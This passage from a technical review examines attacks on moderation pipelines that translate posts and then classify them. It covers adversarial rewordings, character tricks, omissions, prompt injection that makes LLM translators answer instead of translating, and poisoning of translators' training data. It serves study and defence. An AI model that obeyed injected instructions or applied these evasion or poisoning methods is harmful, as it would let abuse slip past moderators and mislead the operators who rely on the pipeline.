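Here y is the old translation, y′ is the new one, and sim is their word overlap, measured as a BLEU score. The correct class is z, and w′ᵢ is the raw score that the classifier gives class i for the new translation. The thresholds t and m are fixed. The margin condition requires a wrong class to score clearly higher than the correct one.

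An example from the study shows the reason for the difference condition. When ACT changed "desperate" to "upsetting" in the film review "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", the translator produced French that means "light and moving, endless". The classifier correctly labelled the French as positive, so the mistake was in the translation. An ordinary attack without ACT's conditions changed the review to "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting". The French was then as gloomy as the English, but the classifier still labelled it positive.

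The label changed from negative to positive both times, so counting changed labels can't distinguish the two errors. It also can't identify rewordings that changed the review's meaning, in which case neither model made a mistake.

| What happened | Reworded source text | Translation, as a person reads it | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled translator | Negative | Positive | Positive |
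| Fooled classifier | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Rewording changed the meaning | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Sadrizadeh and colleagues wanted to test translators, so for them a fooled classifier was a false success. An operator gets a wrong label either way, but the remedies differ. More training may help a classifier that mislabels a gloomy French translation, but it can't help if the translator has turned a gloomy text into cheerful French. A moderator who reads only the translation can catch the classifier's mistake but not the translator's.

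The difference condition is an imperfect filter, because a correct translation can also differ from the old one. In the example, the French translation of the "melancholy" version shares only the word "et" ("and") with that of the original review, so the version would almost certainly have met the condition even though the translator made no mistake.

### How often ACT changed the label

The researchers attacked two dedicated translators, Marian and mBART50. Marian translated English into French and German, and mBART50 into French. X-Guard's translator is adapted from mBART50. The texts came from two sets of film-review sentences, SST-2 and MR, and from AG's News, a set of news items sorted into four topics.

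For each translator, the researchers translated the labelled training data and trained two classifiers on the result. One guided the search and the other judged the wordings found, to guard against those that only exploit a quirk of the first classifier.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard built ACT on two existing attacks. TextFooler replaces a word with others of similar meaning, and BAE uses a language model to find words that would fit in its place. For comparison, they ran three attacks designed only to damage the translation. The most successful of these was their own earlier attack, *TransFool* (2023), which uses white-box access to the translator to make the correct translation as improbable as possible, while penalising changes of meaning and clumsy wording.

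The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Texts | Translator | TransFool | ACT with TextFooler | ACT with BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Marian, French | 10.21 | 40.23 | 38.08 |
| SST-2 | Marian, German | 12.35 | 40.84 | 31.61 |
| SST-2 | mBART50, French | 9.48 | 39.35 | 41.04 |
| MR | Marian, French | 10.56 | 36.37 | 31.64 |
| MR | Marian, German | 14.63 | 26.50 | 21.00 |
| MR | mBART50, French | 12.71 | 40.71 | 32.15 |
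| AG's News | Marian, French | 3.30 | 22.84 | 7.58 |
| AG's News | Marian, German | 3.43 | 18.36 | 7.19 |
| AG's News | mBART50, French | 5.34 | 27.85 | 9.07 |

ACT did better than TransFool in every row, although only TransFool had access to the translator's internals. Targeting the label helped more than that access did. A translator that resists attacks on translation quality may therefore still be a weak point when a classifier uses its output.

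Sadrizadeh and colleagues suggest that AG's News was harder because it has four classes instead of two. Its texts are also longer, with an average of 43 words against 17 in SST-2. A sports report usually contains many words about sport, whereas the sentiment of a short review can depend on one adjective. Abusive comments are probably closer to the reviews, since many are short and contain a single insult.

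The study doesn't state what the success rates are a share of, but they seem to leave out sentences that the classifier already got wrong. SST-2 has 872 test sentences, and before the attack the scoring classifier gave the right label to 90.94% of their French translations, or 793. All the success rates for Marian's French translations of SST-2 correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 793. The 40.23% for ACT with TextFooler corresponds to 319 sentences turned from right to wrong, which is about 37% of all 872.

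For SST-2 translated into French, the TextFooler version of the attack changed 21% of the words, between three and four in an average sentence, and raised perplexity by 200%. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a rise suggests less natural wording. The BAE version succeeded almost as often while changing 15% of the words and raising perplexity by only 59%. It took about 16 seconds per sentence on two high-end graphics processors, compared with 27 for the TextFooler version.

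### How the rate depends on the attacker

The researchers also varied the search and the guiding classifier. The next table shows results for the TextFooler version of the attack against Marian, translating SST-2 into French. The last column gives the overlap between the old and new translations, and a lower number means the attack changed the translation more.

| Search | Success rate (%) | Overlap (BLEU) |
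|---|---|---|
| Stops as soon as the label changes | 28.12 | 58.16 |
| Margin condition only | 37.70 | 52.19 |
| Difference condition only | 36.19 | 31.90 |
| Both conditions (standard ACT) | 40.23 | 29.66 |
| Both, guided by an off-the-shelf French classifier | 31.78 | 28.98 |
| Both, guided by two classifiers | 46.03 | 27.12 |
| Both, and the English must keep its class | 33.92 | – |

The stricter conditions probably raised the success rate because a search that stops at the first changed label often finds a wording that the guiding classifier only narrowly mislabels. The scoring classifier, which was trained separately, may still label it correctly. A search that continues until the translation is very different, or the wrong class is well ahead, finds wordings that both classifiers mislabel. These wordings are also less similar to the original text. On a similarity scale where 1 means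 identical meaning, the reworded English scored 0.89 with the simplest search and 0.84 with standard ACT.

The off-the-shelf classifier is closer to what an outsider would have. It was less accurate than the researchers' own guide (84% against 89%), and with it the attack's success rate fell from 40% to 32%. Keeping the labelled data private made the attack harder but didn't stop it. Keeping the translator private didn't stop it either, because some of ACT's rewordings also worked on translators it hadn't used to create them.

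Attacks succeeded less often when they aimed for a particular class. When ACT had to get AG's News items classified as world news, its success rate in French was 11.20%, about half the 22.84% it reached when any wrong topic counted. Moderation with two labels doesn't benefit from this difference, because the only wrong label for a toxic post is "harmless".

ACT can't run on labels alone. The researchers point to newer classifier attacks that can, but they did not adapt any to translation.

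### Attacking the translator and the classifier together

In another experiment, the attacker accepts a mistake by either model. Sadrizadeh and colleagues give translate-test as the example, though they don't use that name.

They report that this attack succeeded much more often than standard ACT, as they had expected. It also changed the translation less, with an overlap of 59 between the old and new translations, compared with 30 for standard ACT.

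The simplest search in the table above left almost the same overlap, 58, but succeeded on only 28% of sentences. The two searches appear to be nearly identical, except that the attacker in the joint attack can query the classifier that assigns the final label, while in the table a separate classifier assigns it. If so, the joint attack is easy because the attacker has access to the classifier's scores. A moderation service that returns scores gives attackers that access. For a platform that hides its classifier, the rates in the table are the closer comparison.

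### What the human check measured

To find out which model ACT had fooled, the researchers asked native or fluent French speakers to judge the translations from 80 successful attacks on SST-2. Three people labeled each translation positive or negative, and the majority decided. The study reports 71.3% agreement (57 of 80) but doesn't specify what was being compared.

As written, the 71.3% is how often the annotators agreed with the dataset's labels, which belong to the original reviews. In a successful attack, the classifier gives the translation the opposite label. So if the annotators agreed with the dataset on 57 translations, they disagreed with the classifier on those 57, and ACT had mostly caused classification errors. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude instead that most translations had the sentiment the classifier assigned, and that ACT had mostly caused translation errors. This follows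 only if the 71.3% is how often the annotators agreed with the classifier.

The researchers probably meant their conclusion and made a mistake in the comparison with the dataset. If so, the translator was at fault in 57 cases and the classifier in 23. If the comparison is correct as written, these numbers are reversed. The researchers also found that translations had changed slightly more where annotators and classifier agreed (a similarity of 49.5, versus 52.1 where they disagreed). This fits their conclusion, but a gap of under three points among 80 sentences is weak support.

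The annotators saw only the French, so they couldn't tell whether the English rewording had kept its meaning. The researchers relied on earlier human tests of TextFooler and BAE to judge this, but those tests did not involve ACT's stricter conditions, which push the wording further from the original. In one published example, the attack replaces "nothing" with "material" in a film review's phrase "nothing we haven't seen before". This reverses the meaning, yet the new sentence passed the automatic checks.

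In a separate check, an English sentiment classifier gave 72% of the reworded reviews the same label as the originals. The classifier is right about 92% of the time on ordinary reviews, so it may have mislabeled some of the other 28%. Others presumably did change in sentiment, in which case the new French label could be correct. When the researchers required the English label to stay the same, ACT's success rate dropped to 33.92%. About one in three is therefore a safer estimate than 40% of how often ACT produced a wrong label on these reviews.

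### How far the results carry over

The experiment differs from a moderation pipeline in ways that could make the attacks either more or less successful. The attacks worked even though ACT's classifiers had trained on the output of the translator under attack. That training is similar to the round-trip training that reduces distribution shift, so such training does not by itself prevent these attacks. A classifier trained only on human-written English would probably handle odd translations less well and might be easier to fool.

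ACT attacked translation out of English, whereas a translate-test pipeline usually translates into it. Translators and classifiers both tend to be better in English, so the pipeline may be more robust than the systems ACT attacked. The attacker also has worse tools, because the word lists and language models that suggest replacements are better for English than for Nepali. That would hinder an automated search but not a bilingual person who tries wordings by hand.

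### Shifting the sentiment of translations into English

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, attacked translation into English. They used German and Russian news sentences and machine translation systems that had entered a 2019 competition. They aimed to make the translation sound more positive or more negative while the source text kept its sentiment. Their program found the words whose removal most changed the sentiment of the English translation and replaced them with dictionary synonyms. They measured the effect with a sentiment classifier trained on tweets, not on translations.

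As the program replaced more words, the share of German sentences whose English translation the classifier labelled positive rose by more than 30% (apparently percentage points). The attack worked about as well in the negative direction. For Russian, the increase stayed below 20% in both directions. These figures aren't comparable with ACT's success rates because they describe the change in a whole set of texts, and because the classifier that measured the effect had also guided the search, which tends to make an attack look more effective than it is.

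Raina and Gales then made the same kind of synonym replacements directly in the English translations, to see whether attacking through the translator was more or less effective. It was less effective for Russian, but more effective for German as long as the program replaced no more than about 40% of the words. They explain that a direct attack can only swap an English word for a synonym, while a translator may translate an odd German word into a much stronger English one.

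Adding a translator to the pipeline can make the classifier easier to fool when the attacker's search for rewordings includes the translator, which qualifies the finding that translation undoes many attacks. However, the German result may partly reflect the quality of the synonym lists, since a list of loose synonyms gives the attacker more freedom to change the meaning.

The human checks gave clearer results than ACT's, though they also leave doubts. Annotators looked at 50 pairs of source texts in each language and found no change in sentiment in 96% of the German pairs and 98% of the Russian ones. They also labelled 100 English translations from each language. Their agreement with the classifier fell from 93% before the attack to 89% after it for German, and from 92% to 87% for Russian. Raina and Gales conclude that their attack mainly fools the translator.

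The 89% agreement for German could be lower among translations whose label had changed, because the sample wasn't limited to those. If 30 of the 100 German translations had a new label, and the annotators disagreed with the classifier on 7% of the other 70, as they did before the attack, those 70 would account for about 5 of the 11 disagreements. The remaining 6 would be among the 30 with a new label, so agreement there would be 80%. The translator would still be at fault in most of those cases.

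The claim that readers don't notice the changes is harder to accept. Annotators tried to pick out the altered sentences and did no better than chance, with 49% right for German and 52% for Russian. But Raina and Gales don't say whether the annotators were native speakers, and the annotators had Google's English translations to help them, which may have hidden the errors. In the paper's German example, the substituted synonym doesn't match the gender of its article, and the Russian example has a similar mistake. A native reader would notice both, but on social media might take them for ordinary carelessness.

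That German sentence describes an unlucky own goal. The program replaced the word for "unluckily" with a rare one meaning "deplorably", which the translator left out, and the classifier's positive score rose from 8% to 61%. The translator could also leave out an insult if the writer chose a rare enough synonym for it.

Neither study tested whether rewordings change the label as often for abuse as for sentiment, though Raina and Gales warn of harmless posts that turn into hate speech in translation, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues propose hate speech as a further task. Abuse could be easier to hide, because an abusive post may pass if the translator softens one word, whereas reversing the sentiment of a review usually requires a translation that sounds like the opposite. But a post with several insults, or a threat that takes up a whole sentence, gives the classifier more evidence than one adjective.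 Both studies used dedicated translators from around 2020 or earlier. A language model might recognise the intended meaning of an odd synonym where Marian did not, so the success rates are a reason to test a current pipeline but do not predict the result.

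## Omissions, injected instructions and corrupted training data

The rewordings in those experiments changed a few words, and the classifier still received a translation of the whole post. The classifier can also receive a text with a sentence missing, a chatbot's reply instead of a translation, or the output of a translator that someone tampered with months earlier. The label F(T(x)) can then be wrong even if the classifier F is flawless, because T(x) no longer represents the post.

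### Text that disappears

A decoder writes the translation piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing in this procedure checks that every source word has been translated, and a translation that stops early can have a higher probability than a complete one. Suppose a complete translation has 20 pieces and the decoder gives each a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1.2%. If the decoder gives a 15% chance to stopping after the tenth piece, the half-finished translation has a probability of about 1.6%, so it is preferred. Many translation systems adjust their scores for length, which makes early stops rarer but doesn't check for missing content.

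The decoder also learns from training what finished English looks like, so a translation with an omission usually still reads as a complete text. A moderator who reads this fluent translation has no sign that a sentence is missing, whereas a garbled one would show that something went wrong.

Machine translation can also drop single words. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested two commercial translation systems on an English sentence with a rare insult placed between "Nobel Prize" and "Albert Einstein". Of six translations into German, French and Chinese, five left the insult out. The sixth, in French, attached it to the prize instead of the man. The researchers suggest that the systems had learned both neighbouring phrases so well that they skipped the word in between. They picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so five in six is not an error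 rate. But insults often stand right next to the name of their target, so omissions of this kind may remove them.

An attacker can also cause omissions. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to make translation models leave out a chosen sentence in more than half of their trials.

The only visible sign of an omission is the length of the translation relative to the source text. An operator can learn the usual ratio for Nepali and English and look for posts far below it. This check can find a lost sentence, since dropping one of two equally long sentences halves the ratio. It can't find a lost one-word insult in a 20-word post, because the ratio falls by only about 5%, which is well within ordinary variation.

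### Look-alike characters, mixed languages and Latin spelling

Computers store each character as a number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on a screen but have different numbers, so a word with the wrong "a" may match nothing in the translator's vocabulary. The translator then has to work from fragments that were rare or absent in its training data. *Bad Characters*, by Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, describes four kinds of change that a reader can't easily see: invisible characters, look-alike letters, control characters that reorder text on the screen, and control characters that delete it.

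In *Vision-fused Attack*, Xue, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured how well look-alike characters work in Chinese and Japanese. Many Chinese characters differ only slightly, such as 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end"). Their program replaced characters with similar-looking ones, at most one per word, and limited how different the whole sentence could look. It generated the altered sentences by attacking Marian, and the researchers then gave the same sentences to four language models. They also tested a translator that reads text as an image. They counted an attack as successful if the translation's BLEU score fell by more than half. The table gives the percentage of all sentences in a set of Chinese news for which the attack succeeded.

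| Translator into English | Look-alike characters | Best of five other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marian | 38.2 | 23.4 |
| Image-based translator | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.5 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| ERNIE | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| BaiChuan-13B | 21.1 | 19.9 |

An attacker therefore needs no access to a language model to disrupt its translations, although attacks succeed less often against the better models. ERNIE and BaiChuan, both from Chinese companies, were the most robust of the four. Xue and colleagues think that training on large amounts of Chinese lets these models ignore an odd character, as a person does. The image-based translator also did better than Marian, as expected if the altered text looks almost the same. But its BLEU score on unaltered news was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so few people would want to use it.

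The altered sentences were harder to read than the paper's word "stealthy" suggests. In a survey, 105 people saw 20 successful examples from each attack and said which changes left their understanding intact. Calculated from the published scores, the average for the look-alike attack was between nine and ten of the 20. A threat altered this way could still do harm, because readers may not need every word. A moderator could also see fairly easily that someone had altered it.

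The study does not determine the effect on classification. A translation can keep an insult even when its BLEU score falls by half, and the score can hardly change when only the insult is lost.

A filter can detect a Cyrillic letter inside a Latin word before translation, because ordinary words seldom mix alphabets. It can't detect a swap between 未 and 末 this way, because both are common Chinese characters. The only sign of that swap is a translation that makes little sense.

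Mixed languages and transliteration cause similar trouble even when the writer isn't trying to disguise the text. Even if the detector correctly labels a Nepali comment typed in Latin letters, the translator was probably trained on little Nepali spelled that way, so it may mistranslate the words or copy them into the English text unchanged. PolyGuard's mixed-language test used a guard that classifies the original text, so it doesn't measure what translation would lose. Xue and colleagues didn't test either kind of writing.

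An operator can detect copied words by counting the words in the English text that also appear in the source text and are neither names nor English. A high count means that the translation is incomplete, but it doesn't suggest an attack, since millions of people write their language in Latin letters every day. To estimate how much accuracy is lost, a builder can convert the Nepali test set to Latin letters and run it through the pipeline again.

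### When the translator follows the text

A language model receives the operator's instruction and the post as one sequence of text. Markers may show where the post begins, but the model has only learned to treat them as a boundary, and nothing forces it to do so. If the post contains an instruction, the model may follow it instead of translating it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

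Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe it as a competition for attention. A language model has many attention heads, each of which gives different weights to the earlier pieces of text. For each head, they calculate

ρ = S_inst / (S_inst + S_data)

where S_inst is the total weight on the operator's instruction and S_data is the total weight on the text to be processed. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A value near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the operator's instruction, and a value near 0 means that it attends mostly to the text. An injected instruction can shift this balance.

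A successful injection gives the attacker more control than any rewording. The attacker can try to dictate the English text the classifier reads, whereas rewording requires finding source text that happens to translate into something harmless. The classifier may then correctly label a harmless sentence that has nothing to do with the post. The same method could make a harmless-looking post translate into abusive English.

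Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested such attacks on the systems in that year's WMT competition, an annual comparison of machine translators. Every input contained a question, and the attacks, which required only the ability to submit text, tried to make the system answer the question instead of translating it. The first of the five attack formats gave a contrary instruction. The second imitated a finished translation followed by a new task, and the third added a worked example of that task. The fourth and fifth put the second and third into JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

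The researchers checked whether each output was in the right language, whether it ended in a question mark, and whether it was closer to a correct translation or to a list of possible answers. They also had a small GPT-4 model judge whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows two of these measures for the plain contrary instruction, as percentages of outputs.

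| Type of system | Judged an answer, no attack | Judged an answer, attack | Ends in a question mark, no attack | Ends in a question mark, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6 | 46 | 98 | 62 |
| Language models specialised in translation | 6 | 26 | 98 | 95 |
| Commercial online translators | 7 | 14 | 100 | 94 |
| Other competition entries | 6 | 22 | 78 | 72 |

For general-purpose models, both measures show that the attack often worked. For specialised models, they give different results. The judge labelled 26% of the outputs as answers, but 95% still ended in a question mark, so the judge was probably wrong about many of them. It did worse on the format that imitated a finished translation. For one online translator into Hindi, almost every output was in Hindi, ended in a question mark and was closer to the correct translation than to any answer, but the judge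 labelled 96% of them as answers. A correct translation still contains the injected instruction, which may have interfered with the judge as well. A second language model used to check translations is likely to have the same problem.

The paper also averages several measures into a single attack score, which is easy to misread. The score is 0.27 even on questions without an attack. One online system scored zero for translation quality into Hindi without an attack, so it presumably returned nothing usable, but its attack score was 0.57.

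Results for individual models are clearer where the measures agree. With the contrary instruction, the judge found that Claude 3 answered 98% to 100% of the questions it was asked to translate into Hindi, Spanish, Czech, Ukrainian and Chinese, and under 3% of its outputs ended in a question mark. Llama 3 70B answered 98% in Hindi and Spanish, and GPT-4 answered 81% in Spanish. In several other languages, GPT-4 did worst with one of the JSON formats, where most of its outputs were neither translations nor answers, and few were in the target language.

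All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the tests involved translation into English. Only two language pairs had a source language other than English. In those pairs, the general-purpose models answered 23 percentage points more often when the contrary instruction was in Czech or Japanese than when it was in English. So an attacker may gain an advantage by writing in the language the pipeline expects.

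Newer systems still have this weakness. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved its translation service to Gemini language models in late 2025, and users then found that it would sometimes answer a question instead of translating it. In February 2026, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* reported that this happened in "Advanced" mode and that switching to "Classic" mode avoided it. Nobody has published a success rate. Some people in the online discussion *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* could not reproduce the behaviour, at least one of them on 10 February, so it may have depended on settings or Google may already have changed something.

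The incident matters to operators even if Google has fixed it. A translation service can replace a dedicated translator with a language model without changing how customers connect to it, so a pipeline that was safe from prompt injection when its builder tested it may be vulnerable a few months later.

Injections are harder to detect in translate-test than in the WMT tests. When Claude 3 answered a question instead of translating it into Spanish, fewer than 1% of its outputs were in Spanish, so a language check would have caught nearly all of them. But if the pipeline translates into English, an answer in English passes that check. A reply much shorter or longer than the post is suspicious, but an attacker who dictates the output can also choose its length.

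### A refusal is a missing translation

The refusals counted in *Translate, then Detect* are also a security problem. A writer can provoke one without access to the translator by adding content that it is likely to refuse. If the pipeline classifies the refusal as if it were the post, the most abusive posts may get the lowest scores.

The pipeline should therefore have a third outcome besides "harmful" and "harmless", for posts it could not translate. This outcome should cover refusals, empty outputs, error messages and source text returned unchanged.

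Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are toxic, and its translator refuses to translate 20% of the toxic posts and 0.5% of the harmless ones. That makes about 70 refusals, 20 of them for toxic posts. If the pipeline treats refused posts as harmless, its recall can't exceed 80%. If it sends them to moderators, the moderators have 70 more posts to read, but more than a quarter of those are toxic, compared with 1% of all posts. Few other ways of choosing posts for review would find toxic ones at that rate. An attacker could try to flood the moderators with posts that trigger refusals, but the platform could see the increase.

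Detectors for injected instructions can create the same gap, because a rejected post has no translation and needs a person to read it. Qin and colleagues point out that a detector that rejects every text containing an injection also rejects texts that the model would have processed correctly. Their method uses the attention ratios to predict whether the model will follow the injected instruction, and rejects the text only if it predicts that the model will. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an operator can't use it with a translator it can access only through a commercial service.

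### Planted sentence pairs

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the translator's training data so that it later makes an error the attacker has chosen. This changes the translator rather than the post, as the earlier attacks do, so the person who writes the post may know nothing about it. An attacker could train the translator to soften a particular slur, or to add an insult whenever someone mentions a particular person or group. Adding insults this way gets around the obstacle noted earlier, that attackers seldom control what other people write.

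Much of a machine translator's training data comes from the web. Software collects pages that exist in two languages, matches their sentences and keeps the pairs that look like good translations. Anyone who can publish a bilingual page can therefore supply candidate sentence pairs.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, tested whether mining software would collect altered sentence pairs as training data. They changed the English side of correct German–English pairs, so that "help refugees" became "stop refugees". They inserted 144 of these pairs into downloaded copies of news pages from the UN Refugee Agency, then ran widely used mining software on the pages with a strict quality filter. The software kept 35% of the altered pairs and 42% of the unaltered ones. The filter did little to distinguish the two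 because a pair with one wrong word still looks like a good translation.

The researchers then trained translators on data with different numbers of planted pairs. They counted a success when the translator gave exactly the planted mistranslation of the phrase in a new sentence. With a small training set of about 197,000 pairs and all correct translations of the phrase removed, 32 planted pairs gave a success rate of at least 65%.

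The next table shows a much larger test, in which the researchers retrained the German–English system that won the 2019 WMT competition. They used 29.6 million sentence pairs, including 6,356 that translated the German words for "immigrant" correctly. The planted pairs added the word "illegal" to the English translation.

| Planted pairs | Share of training data | Success rate (%) | Translation quality (BLEU) |
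|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.002% | 0.9 | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 15.6 | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3 | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4 | 40.6 |

Attacking a common word in a large system is possible but takes work. Xu and colleagues estimate that planting 4,096 pairs could require dozens of web pages. The quality score does not reveal the attack, because the translator still handles everything else normally. The sign of an attack is a phrase that is consistently mistranslated even though the translator handles its parts correctly in other sentences.

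Many builders train a finished translator further on a smaller data set of their own. The last round of training largely determined whether the poisoning worked. When the researchers poisoned the first round and used clean data in the second, the average success rate never exceeded 3%. When they poisoned only the second round, 32 planted pairs were enough for a success rate near 80%, even when they started from the competition winner. An operator who adapts NLLB to its own posts should therefore be most careful with the small final data set. Adding verified translations of sensitive names and phrases to that set also helps, because they compete with any planted ones.

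### Planted text in one language

An attacker can influence some translators by planting text in the target language alone, because many builders enlarge their training data by back-translation. To train a German–English translator, for example, they take English text from the web, translate it into German with a second model, and use the machine-made German and the original English as a training pair.

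Back-translation makes the attack harder. If the planted English attaches an insult to someone's name, the second model will usually translate the insult into German too, so the training pair is accurate and the translator learns nothing false from it. In their study of single-language poisoning, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of planting text. The simple method added a word to the English. The selective method kept only the sentences where the second model left that word out of the German, so it depends on the same kind of omission as the Einstein example.

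The researchers trained a translator on about 200,000 sentence pairs and 200,000 English sentences, plus 1,024 planted ones. The table gives the percentage of test translations that contained the planted word.

| Planted word and its target | Simple | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| "dopey", Albert Einstein | 68.8 | 50.4 |
| "madman", Van Gogh | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| "wholesome", cigarette | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| "flat", earth | 2.6 | 40.1 |

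The simple method worked surprisingly well, though the second model dropped the planted word in at most 19% of its sentences. The researchers explain that the decoder learns to associate the two words from the English text alone. The method failed for "flat earth" because the training data already contained both words many times in other contexts.

With five million sentence pairs and five million English sentences, the simple method succeeded only 0.7% of the time. The selective method still worked, succeeding 43% of the time in one test even though the researchers had repeated the clean sentence pairs eight times to weaken the planted text. On the smaller data set, repeating the clean pairs enough times gave partial protection but lowered the BLEU score by more than two points. The attacker doesn't need the builder's own back-translation model, because choosing sentences with Google Translate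 worked nearly as well.

### Why low-resource languages are more exposed

Xu and colleagues found that the absolute number of planted and correct examples affected an attack's success more than the ratio between them. A language with few sentence pairs has few correct examples of any given name or phrase, so a small number of planted ones can outweigh them. In their experiments, 32 planted pairs did at least as much damage in the small data set as 2,048 did in the large one, though the small set contained no correct examples. Wang and colleagues add that builders with little text are likely to use everything they can find, including text from dubious sources.

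Both arguments need some care when applied to the Nepali pipeline. Neither study used a low-resource language; their small data sets were reduced samples of German, which has plenty of good text. Back-translation for a Nepali–English translator also uses English text, which is plentiful, so a builder can be selective about it. The Nepali–English sentence pairs are scarce and probably more vulnerable. However, the second model would have to translate from English into Nepali. If it does this badly, it may drop more words, and the selective method would then need less selecting.

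### Filtering out planted text

*Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter that looks for planted phrases before training. The filter first matches English words to source words across the whole data set. For each pair of phrases that occurs often enough, it then removes or replaces the English words and has a language model score the resulting sentences. If the English repeatedly becomes more natural, the filter discards every sentence pair that contains the suspicious phrase.

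The table shows average attack success rates in per cent, before and after filtering.

| Attack | German–English, before | After | Czech–English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs, one word added | 89.1 | 20.0 | 89.3 | 23.3 |
| Planted pairs, longer phrase added | 83.0 | 41.3 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| Planted pairs, word replaced | 57.9 | 40.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Planted English text, simple | 34.1 | 5.2 | 38.4 | 12.5 |
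| Planted English text, selective | 63.8 | 10.7 | 63.8 | 32.3 |

The filter had almost no effect on translation quality. It also discarded many clean sentence pairs, but these were a tiny part of the data. Its results varied widely between phrases. In German, for example, it missed every one of the longer phrases planted next to "vaccine" and "immigrant" but stopped nearly all the others.

The filter is weakest against the changes a moderator most needs to catch. Changing "help refugees" to "stop refugees" reverses the meaning but leaves natural English, so the language model's scores would not reliably favor the original. An attacker trying to hide abuse would probably replace a slur with a mild word in the same way. For Nepali, the language model would not be a problem because it only has to judge English, but matching words between the two languages would be harder because the software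 learns to do this from the same scarce sentence pairs.

An operator who buys translation as a service can't filter the training data and has to rely on the provider to do it. The experiments used dedicated translation systems trained mainly on sentence pairs, so it is unclear how much planted text it would take to produce the same errors in a large language model.

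## Testing and defending the pipeline

The published attack success rates come from other translators, other languages and mostly older systems, so an operator has to attack its own pipeline to find out how vulnerable it is. It should do this before paying for defences, because a better translator won't help if the classifier mislabels good English.

### Fixing the versions and the baseline

A test result applies only to the system that the operator tested. The operator should therefore record the version and settings of every component, including the language detector, the translator's prompt and the decision threshold.

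A translation service's behavior is hard to keep constant, and even a menu setting can affect it. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* describes one person who could get Google Translate to answer questions only with automatic language detection switched on. An operator can save the translations of a few hundred fixed posts and translate the same posts again every week. If many of the translations change, the operator needs to repeat the tests. If the translator samples its output at random, one attempt per post isn't enough, since the same wording may fail on one attempt and pass on another.

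The operator then measures recall and the false-positive rate on native posts that were not used to set each language's threshold. Every later comparison needs this baseline, because a defence that stops most attacks may not be worth having if it doubles the number of harmless posts flagged.

### Attacking what the pipeline gets right

Testers should attack only posts that the pipeline classifies correctly, since a misclassified post needs no attack. Suppose the pipeline correctly classifies 500 of 600 native posts. If testers reword all 500 and find a version that changes the label for 200 of them, the apparent attack success rate is 40%.

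Some of the testers should be bilingual people working by hand, because automated search tools are weaker in Nepali and people are good at this task. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants fooled the classifier 49% of the time, even though they had to keep the text natural and preserve its sentiment.

Testing a classifier with random changes to its input can miss weaknesses that a search for damaging changes would find. In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Tan and Joty replaced phrases in English sentences with their equivalents in other languages and tested a large XLM-R model on XNLI. Random replacements lowered its accuracy from 80% to 75%, but accuracy fell to 8% when a program searched for the most damaging replacements.

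Programs can also write test sentences. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to generate sentences that are hard to translate. It estimates difficulty without a human translation, either by scoring a machine translation with a quality model or by predicting it from the source text alone. These sentences help testers find weak spots, but a translation can score well and still omit an insult that should determine the label, so testers still need to check the final label.

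### Asking speakers about the meaning

The 40% includes rewordings that changed what the post says. If a tester turns a threat into a complaint and the pipeline calls it harmless, the pipeline is right. Suppose speakers of the source language read all 200 successful versions and reject 60 because the meaning has changed. The attack then succeeded on 140 of 500 posts:

(200 − 60) / 500 = 28%

The 60 rejected posts stay in the denominator because the testers attacked them and found no valid wording. If the testers stopped at the first wording that changed a post's label, they should keep trying on those 60, since another wording might work. With 500 posts, the margin of error is about ±4 points. Accuracy across all 600 posts falls from 83% to 60% under attack.

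An average success rate can hide how often attacks get toxic posts passed, which is the error that matters. The 140 valid attacks on 500 posts average 28%, but if 250 of the posts are toxic and 110 of those attacks got a toxic post passed, the evasion rate is 44%, and only 12% of the harmless posts were wrongly flagged.

The 30% rejection rate in this example is realistic. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on English sentiment and abuse classifiers, had five people label each of 5,581 altered texts. The original label still applied to between 61.1% and 73.9% of them, depending on the attack method. Preserving the whole meaning is harder than preserving the label. Participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) gave altered texts an average of 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4 for keeping the original meaning.

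Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", because they may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead ask people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserve the meaning, and require an average of at least 4. Texts altered by TextFooler, one of the two attacks that ACT is based on, averaged 3.28.

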